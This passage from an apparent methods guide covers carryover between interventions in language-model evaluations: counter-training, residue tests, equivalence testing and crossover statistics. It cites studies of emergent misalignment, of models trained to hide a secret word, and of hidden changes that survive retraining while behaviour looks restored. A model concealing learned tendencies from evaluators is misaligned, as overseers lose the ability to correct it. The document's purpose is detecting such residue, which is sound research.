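The team should test the model immediately before each intervention as well as after it. In the invented sequence, a test just before B would give a baseline of 66 instead of 60, so the team would not credit A's residue to B. Testing also disturbs a model less than it disturbs a person. Penn State's *Disadvantages* gives the example of educational tests, which can permanently change people because they learn from taking them. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from a test if the next one starts in a new session with empty memory.

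One baseline run is rarely enough, because even an unmodified model's responses can vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety (2025)* measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when only the random seed changed. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least random sampling, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Several baseline runs show how large a change must be to exceed this random variation.

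Baselines can also make comparisons more precise. If subjects' baselines correlate with their later scores at ρ, adjusting for them reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction ρ², as Guo and Deng show, so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it by about half. The gain depends on differences between subjects, so it can be large across several base models but is absent among copies of one checkpoint, which share a baseline. A matching baseline also doesn't prove that two models will respond equally to the next intervention, as the experiments on late pretraining showed.

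The test itself may also shift the baseline. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that hidden updates to a model or its interface between rounds of data collection can confound a study. To detect this, the team keeps a copy that receives no intervention and retests it in every period. In the four-group example, this copy's score would have risen from 60 to 63, showing that the judge had added 3 points.

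When the untouched copy's score moves, the team can find the source by having the judge rescore the stored answers from the first period. If those scores differ from the original ones, the judge has changed. If they are the same but the copy's new answers score differently, the change is more likely in the software that runs the model.

Subtracting the untouched copy's drift from every other score assumes that the drift affects all models equally. A judge that becomes stricter about half-hearted refusals will lower the scores of a model that gives many of them and hardly affect one that refuses bluntly. It is better to save every checkpoint and test them all together, in random order, with one version of the judge. The untouched copy is then used to check the test rather than to correct the other scores.

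### Interventions that cannot be undone

People can't unlearn a programming technique between periods. Only three of the software-engineering experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed included a washout. One lasted half an hour, in a study of noise, which is probably long enough for an effect of noise to fade. Another lasted a day, in a study of test-driven development (writing tests before the code they check), but a programmer would hardly forget that technique in a day.

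Habits can cause the same difficulty in medicine. Shi and Ye describe an HIV-prevention trial that compared a ring that participants wear for a month with a daily pill. Participants who began with the ring might find daily pills more of a burden, and a washout would not remove that habit. (It would also have been unethical to leave them without protection.)

Reloading the original checkpoint file undoes any change to the weights. If nobody kept that file, a destructive unlearning pass or an edit to the weights that completely removed a direction may be permanent.

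The usual argument for putting such an intervention last is that nothing comes after it. In the Williams square above, D comes first, second, third and last in different sequences, so six of the twelve measurements of A, B and C are taken after D. If D is irreversible, those six are measurements of a damaged model, and the balance of the square doesn't correct them.

Running D last protects the other interventions from its effects, but D then always acts on a model that carries their residues. The team can't tell whether D's score reflects D itself, its position or the earlier interventions. A software experiment that always taught a technique participants can't forget last would have the same problem, since participants would also have had the most practice by then. This is a serious drawback for unlearning, because the order of earlier fine-tunes changed the effect of gradient ascent as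 much as fivefold in experiments by Yu and colleagues.

A separate branch avoids both problems, since D starts from the original checkpoint and no other intervention starts from D's result. Running A, B and C in every order takes 15 runs, and running D on its own branch adds only one. Adding D to the end of all six sequences instead brings the total to 21, but it shows how much D's effect depends on what came before.

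D belongs last when the developer will also apply it last, or when the team can't restore an earlier version and still needs clean results for the other interventions. But last is the wrong place for D if the released model will be trained further. For example, a developer who unlearns hazardous knowledge and then lets customers fine-tune the model needs to test a further fine-tune after the unlearning pass, because harmless data can bring the knowledge back. The team can run this test on D's branch without affecting the rest of the design.

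## Returning a modified checkpoint to baseline, and testing whether it worked

Reloading the saved checkpoint returns a model's weights exactly to baseline. Counter-training, which trains the modified model until it matches its old scores, leaves it with different weights, and the scores alone can't show whether the earlier intervention will affect the next evaluation. Evaluators who can't reload therefore need to run several tests for remaining effects of the intervention, and to decide before they see the results how large a difference from baseline they will accept.

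### Why a waiting period does not transfer

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of what is present. About 3% remains after five half-lives and less than 1% after seven. The Lebanese Ministry of Public Health's *Guide for the Bioequivalence-Module 5*, official guidance on testing generic drugs, recommends waiting until the drug's concentration is too low to measure in any participant, which normally takes at least five half-lives. Even in medicine, this rule accounts only for the drug left in the body, not for lasting changes the drug has caused. Penn State gives the example of a drug that permanently damages the liver, so that patients metabolise every later drug differently.

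Weights don't change with time, so a modified checkpoint won't return to baseline on its own. Many optimizers apply weight decay, but this pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each training step, not towards their earlier values.

Further training can reverse a behaviour, though not at a predictable rate. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then trained the models on correct answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the first fine-tune and fell to 0.43 after the second, so 56% of the increase remained. If each further round removed the same share of what was left, it would take about six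 rounds in total to reach 3%, the amount left after five half-lives.

But the share is unlikely to stay the same. Counter-training lowered the largest trivia model's score from 0.80 to 0.18. The smallest model, which had learned to write insecure code, went from 0.21 to 0.23 after training on secure code.

### Reloading, counter-training and equal preparation

Reloading the original file is the better choice whenever it exists, as long as the team also clears the optimizer and the other state described earlier. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that earlier data can have an influence that is invisible in a model's outputs but persists in the optimizer's running average of gradients and emerges in later training without those data.

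Counter-training is the fallback when nobody saved the original checkpoint. A team may also choose it to remove intervention A while keeping a later one, since reloading the original discards both. Repeating the later intervention on a fresh copy of the original is usually cleaner.

Counter-training is itself an intervention and can have side effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* notes that some problems, such as hallucination, increased in GPT-4o after any fine-tuning, whether the data was good or bad. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a larger side effect in its repeated training cycles. After a round of training on safe financial advice, the model stayed aligned through a second round on risky advice, so an evaluator who tested only that round would have judged the risky data harmless. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared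 once the experimenters matched the lengths.

Counter-training can also lower a misalignment score without undoing what caused it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of aligned data. Most of the aligned sets left little misbehaviour, whether or not they were related to the original source. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then counter-trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 small steps, the main misalignment score was down to 0.1% in the first copy and 0.5% in the second, but the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code.

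A third option is to leave the earlier training in place and fine-tune every model on the same tasks, similar to those in the test, before evaluating them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* as a way to compare models prepared for benchmarks to different degrees. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After all the models received the same fine-tuning on related tasks, both gaps shrank to half a point.

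One test of the method was to fine-tune some of the older models on the task data, deliberately giving them a head start. This created leads of 8.6 and 22.3 points. Training both groups further on the same data cut each lead to 0.6 points.

Part of such a head start is familiarity with the test format. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities of possible completions, but they had a large lead when the same questions were multiple-choice with four options. An earlier fine-tune that taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions could carry over in the same way.

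Equal preparation suits tests of ability, but not tests of refusal or unlearning, where the shared training could change the behaviour being tested. For example, practice on questions about unlearned facts would probably restore them. The method also needs enough training to bring the models level, and the maths set alone had about 600,000 examples. A short fine-tune could widen the gap between copies, because copies with different histories may learn at different speeds. In Schulz's symbol game, the copies were well apart after four updates and about level after sixteen.

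*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data. It trains each model on one randomly chosen benchmark question, then applies reinforcement learning on the rest. Afterwards, model rankings on two maths benchmarks were more consistent with each other. A team that has to keep its test set unseen can't use this version, because the reinforcement stage uses the same questions as the test.

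### Five tests for residue

The table describes five ways to look for what intervention A left in a model that someone has counter-trained.

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the old target | Repeat A's own test, and related ones, on the restored and original models | The behaviour has not fully returned | Any residue that leaves these answers unchanged |
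| Likelihood of the old data | Measure how probable the model finds A's training answers and similar new ones | The model still favours what A taught | Changes in how the model learns |
| Relearning speed | Train the restored copy and a control on A's data and count the steps to a fixed score | Later training can reuse something that A left | Residue that affects only other kinds of training |
| Activation differences | Subtract the original's activations from the restored model's on unrelated text | A constant trace of training remains | Traces that appear only on particular prompts |
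| Distance in weights | Subtract the original weights from the restored ones | The weights are not back | Whether the difference affects anything |

The last two tests require the original weights. A team that has those would normally reload them, but it can use the tests to measure how well a counter-training recipe works before relying on it for a model whose original weights are lost.

Every test except a direct check of the weights also needs a control. Ideally, this is a copy of the checkpoint that received a sham fine-tune instead of A, followed by the same counter-training. Without the control, the team can't distinguish what remains of A from the side effects of trying to remove it.

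### Old behaviour and old data

Behavioural tests of the same model can give conflicting results about whether it has recovered. In the trivia experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations. The score for harmful intentions rose to 0.92 after fine-tuning on wrong answers and fell to 0.09 after fine-tuning on correct ones, which looks like an almost complete recovery, but the harmfulness score for the models' actual answers was still 0.43.

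The harmfulness test was stricter because it counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, a single answer will usually be harmless, but a set of ten has a 40% chance of including a harmful one. Evaluators should draw several answers per prompt and report the worst as well as the average. They should also test more than the main target. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to baseline after 180 steps of counter-training, five times as many as the main score took to return.

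The likelihood test can detect a preference even if it rarely changes the model's answer. This test revealed a trace in the score-matched checkpoints of Huang and colleagues. To interpret the result, the team needs to compare A's training answers with new answers in the same style that the model never trained on. Suppose the average log probability per token is 0.25 higher than the original's for A's training answers and 0.20 higher for the new ones. Only 0.05 of the increase is then specific to A's examples. The other 0.20 is a general shift towards the style, which either A or the counter-training may have caused. The team can use the control copy to separate their effects.

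### Relearning speed

The closest thing to a template for the relearning test comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why people adopted from abroad as young children can relearn the sounds of a language they no longer know. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on German for 8,400 updates, then switched it to French. After 4,000 updates in French, it predicted German word pieces with 25.9% accuracy, about what it would have scored with shuffled audio. Its final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

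When the team returned to German, the first network reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only network (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). Any first language might have helped, so the team also trained a third network on English and then French. The first network needed 12.8% fewer steps than the third. This implies that training on English reduced the steps by only about 2%, even though English is related to German, and that nearly all of the first network's advantage came from its earlier training on German.

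Swapping the earliest layers between the German-history and French-only networks reduced the advantage most, so much of what remained from the German training was probably in those layers. More training in French did not remove these traces. The internal similarity to a German network levelled off after about 15,000 updates and stayed above that of a network never trained on German. However, these networks learned German from scratch, and a fine-tune applied to a finished language model may leave less in the early layers.

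The sham-trained control is the language-model equivalent of the third network. The team should match the two copies' starting scores, train both on A's data in the same order, and repeat the comparison with several seeds. It should use disposable copies, because the test reinstalls A.

Slow relearning doesn't always mean the reversal worked. A model damaged by the counter-training may learn everything slowly, so the team should also time both copies on an unrelated task. Training on harmless data can restore knowledge after an unlearning pass, and a test that uses only A's data doesn't cover this.

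### Activation differences on unrelated text

A narrow fine-tune can change a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position j:

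δⱼ = mean(activation of fine-tuned model − activation of original)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves the shift they share, δ. The team used two methods to interpret it. One inserts δ into a neutral prompt and lists the words to which the model then assigns the highest probability. The other adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method listed "stocks" and terms related to "investing". With the second, a request for a joke about a barista produced advice to triple the risk.

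The experiment covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had developed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, and six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

Minder and colleagues gave their results to an agent based on GPT-5, to avoid relying on their own reading of them. The agent had to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second agent could only chat with the models. A grading model scored the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the aim was roughly right and 4 or more meant the description included specific details.

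| Agent | Questions allowed | Broad aim identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method also worked when the team compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, so a later narrow fine-tune can be detected even when the comparison also includes a much broader one. Chat training left little or no readable trace, and adaptation to a broader domain left a partial one. A negative result is therefore much more reassuring after a narrow intervention than after a broad one.

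Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by favouring baking in every context. When they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values, all three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. For the third, the result on ordinary text was no clearer than for a comparison direction.

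This suggested mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so the team added up to 80,000 samples of web text to 40,000 training documents. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim. In one Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the trace to baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well, a loss that was smaller in the other models.

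Mixing is done during A, so it can't be used to clean up afterwards. It also makes the test less sensitive, and nobody has shown that it reduces carryover as much as it reduces the test's sensitivity. Minder and colleagues say they can't rule out other problems in the mixed models.

On a counter-trained model, the words decoded from the activation difference may come from the counter-training instead of from A. If A taught risky financial advice and the counter-training used safe financial advice, words about finance will appear whether or not any effect of A remains. Subtracting the control copy's activations instead of the original model's removes most of this ambiguity.

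Internal measurements can reveal an effect before behaviour changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the "toxic persona" feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the proportion was higher.

### Traces of training order

Activations can also contain information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about 16,000 historical people, given invented aliases so that the model could not recognise them. When the team averaged the activations for each set and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points lay along a line in the order of training.

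The team then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish people in the first set from people in the last. The probes were more than 90% accurate on people they had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model trained for 30 more passes on all six sets shuffled together, new probes were still about 63% accurate. Nothing in that training distinguished the sets, so the remaining signal must have come from the original order. A model trained on the shuffled data from the start showed no such signal.

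Retraining on an early set moved that set's average to the "most recent" end of the line, so the signal mainly reflects recency. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the signal by the size of the activations or the model's confidence. They found it in several Llama and Qwen models, but none had more than eight billion parameters, and the data were simple.

An evaluator could train a probe to separate A's subject matter from comparable material that the model never saw. Success would show that further training had not erased the history, which is useful to know about a model described as fully restored, but it would not show carryover. The team fine-tuned a model to report which of two sets an alias came from, with 80% accuracy, but it is unknown whether models use this information without such training.

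Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that the later layers of a fine-tuned model can usually still process activations from the version before fine-tuning, and that when they do, the model often behaves like that earlier version. Fine-tuning had changed the model's normal behaviour but left the old computation usable, so a change in behaviour does not prove that a capability or tendency has gone.

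### Distance in weights

A weight distance of zero proves that the weights are back to baseline, but any counter-training will leave a distance above zero, which is hard to interpret. Suppose A moves the weights 3 units in one direction. If the counter-training moves them 4 units at right angles to that, the model ends up 5 units from the original with A's change fully intact. If the counter-training instead cancels all 3 units and adds 5 in another direction, the distance is again 5, but A's change is gone.

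A better measure is the share of A's change that the counter-training cancelled. If a is the change that A made to the weights and c is the change that the counter-training made, the share is

−(a·c) / (a·a)

which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It requires the checkpoint saved after A as well as the original. In the steering experiments by Glass and colleagues, a similar measure stayed below 1% even where behaviour had returned to baseline.

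Total distance from the original is also a poor guide to how long a change will last. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with how much knowledge unlearned models regained when retrained. Across 30 models that still worked normally, the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. The paper's new measure, based on which weights had moved, reached −0.78. Without the models that the team had built on the same principle as the new measure, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the new measure.

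That measure is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. Training moves a weight in proportion to how active its input is. If only the forgotten text activates that input, later training on other text barely changes the weight, so the earlier change survives. For the same reason, counter-training on text that doesn't use the weights A changed will probably leave A's changes in place. The measure was much better at separating targeted edits from diffuse ones than at ranking the diffuse ones, which include most ordinary fine-tunes.

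### Setting a tolerance in advance

Finding no significant difference between the restored model and the original does not show that they are the same, because a test with too few prompts can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with the same problem for compressed models, ruled out this inference in its registered plan: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

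Equivalence testing starts from a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. One test assumes that the true difference is above the tolerance's upper limit, and the other assumes that it is below the lower limit. The analyst concludes equivalence only if the data contradict both assumptions. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the tolerance.

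Suppose the original model refuses 60% of harmful requests, A raises that to 70%, and a team then counter-trains the model. The team expects B to change refusal by about 10 points, and decides before testing that a leftover shift of up to 3 points in either direction would not change its conclusion. It gives the original and counter-trained models the same prompts and counts the prompts that only one of them refuses. The table shows three hypothetical results.

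| Prompts | Only restored model refuses | Only original refuses | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 5 | 3.0 | −0.3 to 6.3 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 88 | 72 | 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 95 | 65 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

The first result is not significant, but it is compatible with a residue of 6 points, more than half of A's original effect. The second establishes equivalence. In the third, the models almost certainly differ, but by too little to matter for this purpose. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example of the third result. Four of 12 language models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the tolerance of 10.

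The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where b and c are the two counts of disagreement and n is the number of prompts. If the models truly refuse equally often and disagree on 8% of prompts, the team needs about 760 prompts for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 3 points, and about 6,900 for equivalence within 1 point. The team should choose the tolerance based on the size of the effect it needs to measure next, and then check whether it can run that many prompts. If B were likely to change refusal by only 4 points, a tolerance of 3 would be far too wide.

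Sometimes a difference matters in only one direction. After an unlearning pass, for example, a team may need to show only that accuracy on the removed facts is no more than 3 points above that of a model that never learned them. *Equivalence Tests*, a practical primer, explains that the analyst can then test against the upper limit alone.

The intervals in the table apply to one restored model, not to the counter-training recipe. Suppose the team repeats A and the counter-training with five seeds and gets differences of 0.8, 3.4, −1.2, 4.1 and 1.4 points. The average is only 1.7, but the 90% interval for the recipe runs from −0.3 to 3.7. The team can use the first copy if it has tested that copy directly, but can't assume the next one will be within tolerance.

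### When behaviour passes and another test fails

A restored model may well pass the behavioural test and fail another. If the team still has the original file, it should reload that file and stop there. Otherwise, the next step depends on which test failed and on what B is.

Faster relearning or a higher likelihood of the old data matters most when B resembles A in content or format. In that case, the team should not use a restored copy with either sign to compare B with an alternative, because the copy has a head start on anything similar to A. If B is unrelated to A, a short trial run of B is more informative than further tests of A. The team applies the first part of B to the restored copy and the sham-trained control, then compares their early scores and the side effects it plans to measure. If either differs by more than the tolerance, the full result for B will probably contain carryover.

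A team can check whether a readable activation difference affects the score by rerunning B's test with the part of the activations along δ replaced by the original model's values, as Minder and colleagues did when they measured prediction error. This requires the original weights, so it is an option when the team has them but counter-trained to keep a later change. If the score changes more than it does when the same replacement is made along a comparison direction, the activation difference is contributing to it. If the score doesn't change, the activation difference is probably harmless for this test, though it could affect another.

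Every counter-trained model has a nonzero weight distance, so that alone is no reason to reject a copy. A cancelled share near zero is more serious, because it means the counter-training has hidden A's change without removing it, and B may bring it back.

More counter-training adds changes of its own, and stopping as soon as every test passes selects for lucky scores. If the team continues, it should fix the number of extra steps beforehand, give the control copy the same steps, and run the final check on prompts it has not used before. If the residue remains, the team can still evaluate B on this model, but it will be measuring the effect of B after A and counter-training, not the effect of B on the original model.

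## Analysing and reporting a sequenced evaluation

When evaluators test two interventions in both orders, they can compare first-period scores, second-period scores or the average of both periods. Only the first-period comparison is free of carryover. The other two are biased by an amount that depends on how much the carryover from the two interventions differs, and a statistical test on the same data is usually too weak to show that this difference is small enough to ignore.

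### What each comparison estimates

Liu and Zhang treat each score as a baseline plus the effect of the current intervention and, in the second period, the carryover from the previous one. Let τ be A's average advantage over B on fresh copies. Let c_A be the carryover that A leaves for B, and c_B the carryover that B leaves for A. The average scores are then:

| Order | First period | Second period |
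|---|---|---|
| A, then B | m₁ + τ | m₂ + c_A |
| B, then A | m₁ | m₂ + τ + c_B |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the scores that B would get in each period without carryover. They can differ, for example because the judge model changed. Subtracting B's score from A's within each period removes them:

first period: τ

second period: τ + (c_B − c_A)

average of both: τ + (c_B − c_A)/2

The carryover gap is c_B − c_A. In the invented refusal example, τ is 10, c_A is 6 and c_B is 1, so the gap is −5 points. The difference is 70 − 60 = 10 in the first period and 71 − 66 = 5 in the second, which gives an average of 7.5. More training runs would make this average more precise, but it would still converge to 7.5.

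If both interventions leave the same carryover, it cancels when their scores are subtracted. Suppose B also left 6 points. A would then score 76 after B, and the second-period difference would be 76 − 66 = 10, the correct answer. Carryover can vary between copies, as long as its average is the same after A as after B. But B's score of 66 would still be 6 points too high, so the 10-point difference between A and B would be right, while an estimate of how far B moves the model from its original 60% would be wrong.

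Two orders alone can't separate carryover from a change over time. In the HIV-prevention trial that Shi and Ye analysed, consistent use was 7.6 percentage points higher for the monthly ring than for the daily pill in the first period, and 8.4 points higher in the second. Carryover, a change over time or chance could explain the extra 0.8 points.

A team that ran more copies in one order than in the other should average within each order, then average the two results. Suppose eight copies receive A and then B, four receive B and then A, and the judge adds 3 points to every second-period score. A leads by 70 − 69 = 1 point in the larger group and by 74 − 60 = 14 in the smaller one. The average of the two groups is still 7.5, but the average over all twelve copies is 5.3, because the judge's change no longer cancels. Liu and Zhang simulated a similar case with a two-to-one split, a shift over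 time and no carryover gap. The 95% confidence intervals from the simple average over subjects contained the true effect only 7.7% of the time.

They recommend a regression that gives the right answer for any split:

score = b₀ + b₁·A + b₂·P + b₃·A·P

A is 1 for scores after intervention A and 0 for scores after B. P is 1 in the second period and 0 in the first. The first-period difference is b₁ = 10, the gap is b₃ = −5, and the pooled estimate is b₁ + b₃/2 = 7.5. The standard errors should be clustered by copy, because the two scores from each copy may be correlated.

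Subtracting each copy's score just before an intervention removes carryover only if the carryover stays constant during that intervention. In the invented example, A's residue would have to stay at 6 points throughout B's training. If the training instead reduces the residue to 2 points, the copy's score falls from 66 to 62, and B appears to lower refusal by 4 points. Dwan and colleagues discourage this kind of analysis in trials because it can make the estimate less precise and even biased. The team should still report the baseline scores, since they can show that the starting level has shifted.

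### Why a carryover test should not choose the analysis

An older method, which Shi and Ye trace to a 1965 paper by Grizzle, has two stages. The analyst first tests whether the second-period difference is significantly different from the first-period one. The analyst then reports the first period alone if it is, and pools both periods if it isn't.

One problem is the test's low power. Suppose the team in the invented example trains eight copies in each order, the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, and a copy's two scores are independent. The gap estimate combines four averages of eight scores, so its standard error is √(4 × 3²/8), or about 2.1 points. At the 5% significance level, the test would detect the true gap of 5 points only 65% of the time, even if the team knew the standard deviation exactly. It would detect a gap of 3 points 29% of the time. By contrast, the estimate of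 the first-period difference between A and B has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the team would have a 92% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

Liu and Zhang prove a general version of this result. The carryover test has less power than a first-period test of the treatment effect if the gap is no larger than that effect and each subject's two scores are not negatively correlated. A study large enough for its carryover test to be reliable could therefore have detected the effect from the first period alone. They also show the weakness in data from a survey about welfare spending. After they subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from one group's second-period answers, the test still found no significant gap.

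Reed repeats older advice to run the test at a 25% significance level. In the invented example, that would raise the detection rate for a 5-point gap to 89%, but it would also produce false positives in a quarter of evaluations with no gap.

Peter Freeman described the other problem in 1989, and changing the threshold does not fix it. The carryover test uses the first-period scores, so an unusual first period can trigger it. The method therefore tends to discard the second period when it is most needed to correct the first. Suppose there is no gap and A's true advantage is 10 points, but by chance the first period gives 13.5 and the second gives 9. The difference of 4.5 points is significant, so the analyst discards the second period and reports 13.5, with a 95% interval from 10.6 to 16.4. Pooling would have given 11.3, with an interval from 9.2 to 13.3, which contains the true value.

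Freeman calculated, in figures reproduced by Liu and Zhang, that a nominal 95% interval could contain the true effect as little as 56% of the time. Freeman assumed normally distributed outcomes and equal groups. In 2026, Liu and Zhang extended the result to other distributions, unequal groups and effects that vary between subjects. They also proved that even with no carryover gap, the interval contains the true effect too rarely whenever pooling is more precise than using the first period alone, which is the only case where pooling is worth considering.

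The table applies their formula to the invented evaluation with eight copies per order. The last three columns show how often a nominal 95% interval would contain A's true advantage.

| True gap (points) | Test detects a gap | First period only | Always pool | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 3 | 29% | 95% | 71% | 77% |
| 5 | 65% | 95% | 35% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99% | 95% | under 1% | 95% |

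The two-stage method recovers at a gap of 10 points only because the test almost always rejects, so the team uses only the first period's data. The worst case is more severe when a subject's two scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, which might arise if each subject is a different base model, the two-stage interval can contain the true effect as little as 24% of the time.

Dwan and colleagues advise against the carryover test. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, call the two-stage analysis discredited but note that researchers still use it. Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, makes the same complaint more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

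Higgins and colleagues also warn that a trial which reports only first-period data may be biased, especially if the investigators chose that analysis after testing for carryover. The same applies to a language-model evaluation if the team ran two periods and dropped one after seeing the scores. That team may report the same kind of number as one that planned from the start to compare fresh copies, which is a sound design, but it could choose which result to report.

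### Arguing for a small gap, then testing the conclusion

Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers who pool should first explain why they expect the carryover gap to be small, then report how large the gap would have to be to change their conclusion.

The best argument for a small gap is that the team reloaded the original file before every intervention and each copy passed the reset test. If the team had to counter-train, it can use its equivalence results instead. For example, if those results place the residue of each intervention within 3 points of zero on the outcome measure, the gap is at most 6 points and the bias in the pooled estimate is at most 3. But this reasoning covers only a shift in the starting level. Copies with equal scores can still respond differently to the next intervention, so the team also needs the short trial run of B described earlier.

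Similar interventions can support a weaker argument. Two fine-tunes with the same number of steps and kind of data may well leave similar residues, but an unlearning pass and a steering hook almost certainly won't.

To test the conclusion, the team subtracts half of a hypothetical gap from the pooled estimate and checks whether the result is still significant. For a positive estimate, the smallest gap that would overturn significance is

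2 × (pooled estimate − 1.96 × standard error)

In the invented example, the pooled estimate is 7.5 and its standard error is 1.06, so the threshold is 2 × (7.5 − 1.96 × 1.06) = 10.8 points. Liu and Zhang express this threshold as a multiple of the pooled estimate, which is 1.45 here. With only sixteen copies, the team should replace 1.96 with the t value of 2.14, which lowers the threshold to 10.5 points.

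To overturn the finding that A raises refusal more than B, B's residue would have to add at least 10.5 points more to A's score than A's residue adds to B's. In fact, A's residue adds more, which hides part of A's advantage. The finding is therefore robust, although the figure of 7.5 is wrong.

A stronger claim can be much easier to undermine. Suppose A costs more to run, and the developer will use it only if it beats B by at least 5 points. Subtracting 5 inside the brackets of the formula gives 2 × (7.5 − 5 − 2.08), or about 0.8 points. A gap of that size in A's favour would be enough to undermine the claim, so the pooled data barely support it. The first-period data support it much better, with an estimate of 10 points and a 95% interval from about 7 to 13, and require no assumption about carryover.

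Published studies offer some guide to plausible gaps, but only for surveys. Liu and Zhang reviewed eight papers on survey experiments with significant pooled estimates. The absolute size of the gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, and on average it would have had to reach 1.17 times the estimate to overturn significance. Evaluators should not use the 0.35 figure for language models, where residues can be far larger than the effect under study, as Glass and colleagues found with embedded steering.

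A team that saved every checkpoint and scored them all together can measure carryover instead of assuming a value. In the invented example, A's estimated carryover is 6 points, with a standard error of 1.5 and a 95% interval from about 3 to 9. Each carryover estimate is more precise than the estimated gap between the two, which has a standard error of 2.1, and is more useful to a developer who plans to apply both interventions.

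The sensitivity analysis supports only conclusions about whether an effect exists and its direction. It doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect or make the pooled confidence interval valid. A team that needs to know how much better A is should report the first-period result.

### When a crossover still has more power

In *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, Willan and Pater (1986) calculated how much carryover it would take to make a crossover trial worse, in both power and precision, than a trial that gives each patient only one treatment. They concluded that in many situations the amount is substantial and unlikely to occur, so a crossover trial may be better at detecting a difference even if carryover slightly biases its estimate. Many authors used to recommend the one-treatment design whenever they suspected carryover.

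Shi and Ye give a condition for power. If carryover shrinks the apparent effect, the crossover is more powerful as long as half the gap, as a share of the true effect, is below

1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between a subject's two scores. The limit is 41% of the effect at a correlation of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.7. The rule does not apply when carryover exaggerates the effect, because the test then produces too many false positives.

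For copies of one checkpoint, ρ is probably near zero, which gives a limit of 29%. In the invented example, half the gap is 2.5 points, or 25% of the true effect, which is just under the limit. The crossover's pooled estimate is 7.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 6.7 for the first period alone. Pooling therefore makes it slightly easier to show that A and B differ, even though it understates the difference by a quarter.

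But the advantage disappears if the team counts training runs instead of copies. With the crossover's 32 runs, a branched design could test each intervention on 16 fresh copies. It would estimate the true 10 points with a standard error of 1.06, which puts the expected estimate 9.4 standard errors from zero. Willan and Pater's argument is therefore useful mainly to teams that have several comparable models but can't restore any of them after the first intervention.

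### What to report

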